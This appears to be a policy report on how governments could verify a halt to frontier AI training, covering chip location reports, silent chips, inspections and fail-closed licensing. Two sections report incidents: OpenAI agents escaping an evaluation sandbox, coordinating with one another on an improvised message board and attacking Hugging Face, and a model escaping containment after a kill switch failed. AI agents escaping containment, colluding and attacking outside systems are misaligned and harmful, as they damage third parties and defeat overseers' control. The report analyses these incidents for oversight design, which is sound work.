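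Information about older chips would be incomplete even at participating sites, because Fleet Intelligence does not attest them and the Act would not cover most of those already abroad. An H100 is slower than a Blackwell chip, but a large enough cluster of H100s can still train a frontier model.

A site can also be offline. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks don't work during shipping or storage, because the chips have to be installed and connected to a network. A data centre could also deliberately keep its chips off the internet. This would hinder a secret developer little, because training doesn't need an outside connection once the data is in the building.

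These gaps are more serious together than separately, because a developer who wants to hide will choose chips that fall into them. For example, Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China, enough for about 20 clusters of 32,000. Many of those chips are probably scattered, but location reports would not show whether someone had brought some of them together.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A similar approach to AI would combine chip reports with power records, satellite images, suppliers' sales data and information from employees.

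*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that investigators could also catch hidden training runs by checking that every publicly available model comes from a verified run. A model that doesn't would be evidence of a secret run. This could work after a model is released, but in an emergency the developer may not intend to release it.

### How long it would take to build a system for verifying a halt

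*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready each tool for a halt was in July 2025. It gave high ratings to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors and to inspecting data centres. It gave a low rating to location tracking built into hardware, meaning on its scale that no working prototype existed. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, so they had little reason to understate how ready the technology was.

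Avellar and Grunewald are much more optimistic about location checks than Barnett and colleagues. In September 2026 they rated the delay-based method as highly effective and thought it could be in use within about a year. Part of the difference is timing, since Nvidia had announced its own location technology between the two assessments. The two groups also have different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, while Barnett and colleagues want secure hardware that governments could rely on for a worldwide halt. That hardware would have to withstand a state, which might be able to extract the keys from thousands of chips. Location checks can therefore be ready for export enforcement but still inadequate for a treaty.

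Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to make sure none left, if governments let them in. Most of the other methods in their 2024 report need years of research first. Ansari says in a survey that meters built into chips could take up to eight years to become widespread, and that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

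*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most direct assessment of an emergency system. They considered an agreement between countries to detect dangerous computations, warn one another and respond. They judged that countries could not verify such an agreement today, and rated it "maybe" after five years of serious effort. They judged that countries could verify ordinary rules about what data centres may compute after the same five years of effort.

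The rating is lower partly because of problems with how countries would respond to an emergency. If several countries shared a way to switch off dangerous AI systems, one of them might use it to damage a rival. If a few countries could veto its use, it might almost never be used. Harack and colleagues also warn that governments can't be relied on to report their own accidents, citing the Soviet Union's attempt to conceal the Chernobyl disaster. They add that thinking about AI emergencies is still at an early stage, so the five-year figure is a rough judgement.

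These political obstacles are smaller when a government deals with companies on its own territory, because it has courts and police and needs no other country's consent. It would still need a procedure for following up a suspicious signal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open research question, with inspectors and log searches as possible next steps after an alarm. The video inspections and visits that Avellar and Grunewald propose for exports might be too slow in an emergency unless the government already had inspectors on call and an access agreement with the companies.

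### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents through cybersecurity evaluations in an environment it intended to be isolated, but they found ways to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, they told other agents about these methods on an improvised message board.

Location reports would have been accurate throughout the attack, but they would have shown nothing unusual. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI was already using for the tests, so no chip had to move.

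Usage data would probably not have helped much either. The chips were running finished or nearly finished models, not training a large new one, and agents attacking a website use chips in much the same way as agents writing software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in its investigation. Even if each had its own server with eight GPUs, which is unlikely because one server can run many agents, they would have used about 9,600 chips. A large developer's ordinary work could hide a load of that size.

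The useful evidence was in OpenAI's own systems. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage on a server that stored software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, and rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the message board. It then resumed the evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

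OpenAI later extended its monitoring of what its models do with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Its teams are supposed to pause the activity if a critical security boundary has likely been breached, unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A rule requiring developers to forward such alerts would be more likely to warn a government about an attack like this than any report from the chips.

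### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, another internal OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of them on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report.

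Outsiders could not have confirmed the pause from the chips' locations, which would not have changed. Electricity use might not have confirmed it either, because the pause applied only to the most powerful models. OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve customers or train smaller models without breaking its promise.

OpenAI's earlier pause in August stopped only some of its training. The company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But it continued smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI had also stopped some uses of its models in research clusters right after the Hugging Face attack, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. On a given day, some chips in a cluster might have been idle while others were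 doing permitted training.

Suppose inspectors had checked 59 random chips during such a pause and found 20 of them training. They would have needed to know which model each chip was training and whether OpenAI had approved that job. A power meter or load counter can't show either, so they would have needed the company's list of jobs and a way to check it, such as rerunning a sample of the work. FlexHEG processors could in principle check the list automatically, but OpenAI's chips don't have them.

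People with access to the company could have checked much sooner. An inspector on site could have compared the job list with the chips' activity and interviewed the engineers. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower protection likely to be effective for many kinds of AI agreement, and neither needs new hardware. Outside evaluators got some access to OpenAI that autumn. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. They were looking for ways a model could escape, not trying to confirm that training had stopped.

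The restart would have been just as hard to see from outside. The UA.News article mentions the findings of 23 October, so it appeared at least three weeks after training resumed. If OpenAI made no earlier announcement, anyone relying on its public statements would have gone on believing that the models were paused.

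## How the reports could be switched off, and what silence would mean

An owner who wants to hide a cluster from a government can send false reports or stop sending reports. Sending false reports takes skill, for example to copy a chip's key and fake its location, and investigators who discover the trick have proof of cheating. Stopping the reports is much easier and is weaker evidence of cheating, because honest owners' chips also go silent from time to time.

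### What each design needs from the owner

Reporting systems differ in how much they depend on the owner's cooperation. The table starts with the most dependent.

| Design | What the owner must do | What would end the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Optional software | Install it and leave it running | Removal, changed settings, loss of the network connection |
| Software required by contract | The same, or break the contract | The same |
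| Firmware | Accept the update that adds it, and keep the chip connected | Loss of the network connection, offline operation |
| Tamper-resistant processor on or beside the chip | Keep the chip connected | Loss of the network connection, offline operation, physical tampering |

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia launched it. Companies could remove it just because they preferred another monitoring tool, so an official would have learned almost nothing if the reports had stopped.

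Cloud companies that must now run the software would break a condition of doing business with Nvidia if they removed it. The risk of losing partner status or future supplies should deter a company that wants more chips next year, but it is a much weaker deterrent for one that already has all the chips it needs for a training run.

Firmware is harder to remove, because the chip accepts only versions that Nvidia has signed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* (2025) that a standard update could add location checks to Nvidia GPUs already abroad, though only if their owners install it. The GPU also relies on the server's CPU and the building's network to send its responses to these checks, so an owner who cannot alter the firmware can still block the responses.

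If a chip has a tamper-resistant processor such as FlexHEG, its owner cannot tamper with the reporting without risking the chip, because the enclosure may destroy it on detecting an intrusion. But the owner can stop the reports and still have working chips by disconnecting the building from the network. Better hardware therefore makes reports harder to falsify but no harder to stop, unless the chips need something from outside to keep running.

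### Why a silent chip proves little

A chip can be silent because it has failed, because a technician is repairing its server, or because someone has changed a firewall setting. It may also not have been installed yet. If a million chips a year each spent four weeks between the factory and the rack, about 77,000 would be silent for this reason at any time. A registry would need to record when each chip should first respond.

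Suppose a government monitors a million installed chips and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, fail to answer on a given day. The 1 percent is illustrative, since nobody appears to have published how often AI chips fail to answer in ordinary use. If 2,000 of the silent chips belong to a diverted batch and the other 8,000 are silent for innocent reasons, an official who accused the owner of a randomly chosen silent chip would be wrong four times out of five.

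The daily total might not reveal the batch either, because chips go silent in groups. A faulty switch can cut off hundreds at once, and maintenance at a large site can cut off thousands. If the number of chips silent for innocent reasons ranges from 6,000 to 12,000, a total of 10,000 that includes the batch looks normal. If chips failed independently, the total would typically vary by only about 100 from day to day, and an extra 2,000 would be obvious.

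Waiting helps a lot, because most chips that were not diverted start reporting again. If half of those still silent return each day, 1,000 of the 8,000 will be silent after three days and about 60 after a week. The 2,000 diverted chips will all still be silent, so an official who waits a week before assuming that a silent chip was diverted will be right about 97 percent of the time. That is a good result for a smuggling investigation, but in an emergency a developer could use the same week to complete most of the last tenth of a 90-day training run.

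Some chips stop reporting permanently for innocent reasons, such as being replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a yearly replacement rate of 0.45 percent, from a study of 1,056 GPUs. At that rate, owners of a million chips would replace about 375 a month. Unless the owners reported the replacements, the old chips would build up on the suspect list.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest assuming the worst when a chip answers slowly. If officials did the same when a chip went silent, they would wrongly treat the owners of 8,000 chips as suspects every day. Giving owners time to reconnect would make the rule fairer, but it would also help anyone trying to finish a run.

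Trade associations want someone to validate location checks "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The associations are right that penalizing missing reports requires knowing how often chips fail to report for innocent reasons. Commerce could measure that rate by requiring reports for several months before imposing any penalties.

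### When a whole site goes silent

Officials can see much more if they group the chips by site. If the 2,000 diverted chips came from a data centre with 5,000, the number of silent chips there would jump from about 50 to more than 2,000. That jump would be hard to miss, even though the total across all million chips would look normal. If the smugglers had taken two chips from each of 1,000 sites, grouping would not help.

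A frontier training run needs a large site, and a large site that stopped reporting would be easy to notice. On a normal day, a site with 32,000 chips would have about 320 silent ones. If all 32,000 stopped answering within a minute, the only plausible cause would be something they share, such as a power cut, a broken cable, a bad software update or a decision by the operator. If unrelated sites in the same region went silent together, officials should first suspect their own landmark servers or the internet connections between them.

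Most alarms would still have innocent causes. About 31 sites of this size would hold a million chips. If each lost contact twice a year because of an ordinary fault, officials would get 62 alarms a year, more than one a week. A single deliberate disconnection that year would be one alarm among 63.

Instruments that don't depend on the chips would help explain why a site has stopped reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes monitoring AI chips with separate devices, including power meters, partly to avoid relying on the chips' security. If a site stops reporting but still draws 30 megawatts, its chips are probably still working, while a drop to almost no power use means they are probably off. The meter would need its own connection, since otherwise one broken cable could cut off both its readings and the chips' reports.

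The difference between switching servers off and disconnecting them matters most after an order to halt. A developer might obey by switching off its servers, or disobey by disconnecting the building from the network and continuing to run them. Both would end the chips' reports. The order should therefore require the developer to keep the chips connected and responding, and should treat silence as a breach unless the developer can show that a fault caused it.

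Some sites would have permission not to send reports, because companies and governments deliberately keep certain data centres off the internet, usually for security. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Chip Security Act's option for these sites is audits. Officials would need to know in advance which sites are offline. Otherwise, an owner could later claim that a missing cluster had always been offline.

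### Checks that could explain the silence

The fastest check is to telephone the data centre, then its electricity or internet provider. If the answers are unconvincing, officials would need to see the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to do this. The table uses their ratings and their figure of 24 to 48 hours for returns. The other times are rough estimates.

| Check | Effectiveness | Time to a first result | Fast enough for an emergency? |
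|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Hours if inspectors are nearby and may enter, otherwise days or longer | Only with preparation |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Minutes, if already installed | Yes |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Hours, if the owner cooperates | Possibly |
| Return of selected chips | High | 24–48 hours | Usually not |

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, inspectors would first review the licence, the inventory and a map of the racks, then visit the site and check a sample of chips. They would also test whether the equipment works. They would verify the identity of the people showing them around, because prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants posed as a law firm's assistant during a staged inspection. In an emergency, inspectors could skip most of the document review and start with simpler questions, such as whether the servers are running.

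Fixed cameras are faster because nobody has to travel. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, which would record any attempt to block it. A certificate stored in each camera would show which device the video came from. They also suggest laser scanners to detect movement around the racks, since an owner might replace the live video with AI-generated footage. The cameras could show within minutes whether staff were removing equipment, but not what the chips were computing.

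Where nobody has installed cameras, an employee can carry one through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live video. Avellar and Grunewald describe this as a scheduled session, so officials would have to agree with owners beforehand on a shorter notice period. A refusal would be a good reason to send inspectors, though it would not prove that a run was continuing.

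Asking owners to send chips to an American embassy or trade office is better suited to detecting smuggling. Officials could choose from the silent chips instead of the whole registry, which would help even though most silent chips have not been diverted. In the example above, one silent chip in five is diverted, so requesting 14 silent chips at random would give officials a 96 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip, which its owner should struggle to produce. They would need to request about 1,500 chips from the full million for a similar chance.

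Someone inside the company might explain the silence sooner than any of these checks. The Foundation for American Innovation supports another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. The reward would encourage employees to report smuggling, but the bill might not cover an employee who reports a dangerous training run on legally owned chips.

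All of this works best on owners who want to avoid getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues rank adversaries in three levels. Those at the first level spend little on evasion and are very keen to avoid discovery, those at the second spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those at the third, the most determined, don't care who finds out. The most determined owners can ignore phone calls and lock the doors. A government could send the police if the site were on its own territory, but it would have few quick options abroad.

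### Licences that run out

A fail-closed design deals with such an owner by making the chip stop or slow down when its authorisation expires. The main proposal is offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues divide into a licence, a meter that counts how much work the chip has done, and a mechanism that limits the chip when the licence runs out.

The licence is a small digital file. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives an example of a licence that lets one chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular ticks that set a processor's pace. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so this licence would last just under a week of continuous use.

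The regulator signs the licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. The licence names the chip it is for, so it won't work on another. It also has a number that goes up with each new licence, which lets the chip reject old ones. The chip has to store this number and its remaining allowance while it is off, or a restart could restore the allowance.

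When the allowance reaches zero, the chip might stop completely or lose only some of its abilities. Ansari describes a version that reduces a GPU to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that chip licences could arrive over the internet or on physical media, so licensing could also work at offline sites. But a licence does not show where a chip is. To penalise silence, the regulator would have to refuse a new licence to any chip that had not passed a location check or an inspection.

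With week-long licences, this rule would resolve most of the 10,000 cases of silent chips automatically. Nearly all the chips that had not been diverted would reconnect in time to renew, and only about 60 of them would stop by mistake. The 2,000 diverted chips would stop within a week of use, even if nobody knew where they were. But because the meter counts cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. Licensing by calendar time would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the owner could not set back.

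The 2024 proposal estimated that, in the best case, firmware licensing could reach new chips and those already sold within 12 months, and that a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. The estimate for chips already sold looks optimistic, because their owners would have to install an update whose main effect is to let someone else disable them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a hardware off-switch made of thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit controls a piece of essential logic and requires its own authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat every circuit without damaging the chip, whereas normally one weak point is enough. This would work well against someone attacking the circuits one at a time, but much less well against a design flaw that all the circuits share or a stolen licensing key.

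### Outages and stolen keys

A chip stops when its licence expires, whether the regulator refused to renew it or the regulator's server broke down. Suppose licences last a week and owners renew them when half the time is left. Every chip has at least three and a half days remaining when an outage begins, so a two-day outage stops none of them. But a government that refuses renewals to halt a dangerous run has to wait at least three and a half days for the first chips to stop, and up to a week for the last.

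Shorter licences would let the government halt chips faster. With six-hour licences, it could stop every licensed chip at a site the same day, but a six-hour server failure would stop every honest chip too. A million chips would need at least four million licences a day, and delivering them to offline sites on physical media would hardly be practical. A regulator might normally use long licences and issue short ones only to sites that worry it, but it couldn't halt those sites quickly until their existing long licences had expired.

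Tying licences to location checks adds another way for chips to stop working, even chips whose owners follow the rules. Someone could flood the landmark servers with traffic and prevent chips from proving where they are. The regulator would then have to suspend the rule or let the chips' licences expire. A paper or telephone backup would reduce the damage, but a dishonest owner could try to use it too.

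Someone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences that every chip would accept. Diverted chips could then run indefinitely, and the regulator might not notice. The thief might also be able to make chips reject genuine licences, depending on how the chips number them, and could demand payment for not doing so.

Recovering from a theft would be difficult. According to Ansari, Petrie's design fixes the public key permanently in the chip. This stops the owner from replacing the key, but it would apparently also stop the regulator from doing so after a theft. A firmware version of the design could receive a new key through an update, but an owner who benefited from forged licences would have no reason to install the update.

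Requiring several signatures is a partial solution. If chips accepted a licence only if three of five governments had signed it, a thief would need to steal three keys, and the chips would keep working with two governments offline. If all five had to sign, theft would be harder, but any one of them could stop the chips by refusing or failing to respond. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory as an open problem and rates shared control of training runs as speculative.

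### Foster's licensing bill

Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill with a fail-closed rule. The bill would track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. The Chip Security Act covers location checks but not blocking chips from starting up.

In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America, it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Infobae reported that Foster also said the Huang scandal had increased support among his colleagues for checking where chips are. Colleagues who support location checks may not vote for a system that can stop chips.

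Foster's public description of the bill leaves out details that would determine how useful it would be in an emergency. If a chip checks its licence only when it starts or connects, a run already under way could continue until someone restarted the machines. The run would stop sooner only if the licence expired while the chip was working. The bill would also have to say whether the rule covers chips in the United States. If it covered only exports, the government could not use it to stop a run in Texas.

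### Why industry and foreign buyers object

Data-centre operators would worry that a fault outside their control could stop equipment they have paid for. A cloud company may rent the same chips to a hospital, a bank and an AI developer, and all three would lose service if the licences expired. Chipmakers would also have to persuade customers to accept that risk even though a competitor might sell chips without it.

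Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever controls the licences gains leverage over every country that depends on the chips. In a trade dispute with Malaysia, for example, Washington could threaten to let the licences of Malaysian data centres expire. Even if it never did, Malaysian companies would have to plan for the possibility. Some proposals would divide this authority among several countries, but Ansari says nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

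The Foundation for American Innovation replies that the Chip Security Act does not call for kill switches. That is a fair defence of the Act, but it does not answer objections to Foster's next bill.

Proponents of licensing have better replies. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some chip features. It shows that companies will accept some licensing in hardware they own, though losing an extra feature harms a customer much less than having a whole cluster stop. A regulator could reduce the harm by limiting only one capability, such as the fast links between chips. A data centre could then keep serving smaller models during an outage but could not easily continue a frontier training run.

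Licensing might also allow more exports. O'Gara and colleagues argue that officials who could deactivate diverted chips would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use. This could appeal to buyers in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States. But O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that officials might need extremely high confidence in the system before relaxing existing controls, so buyers would accept the off-switch before knowing whether they would get more chips.
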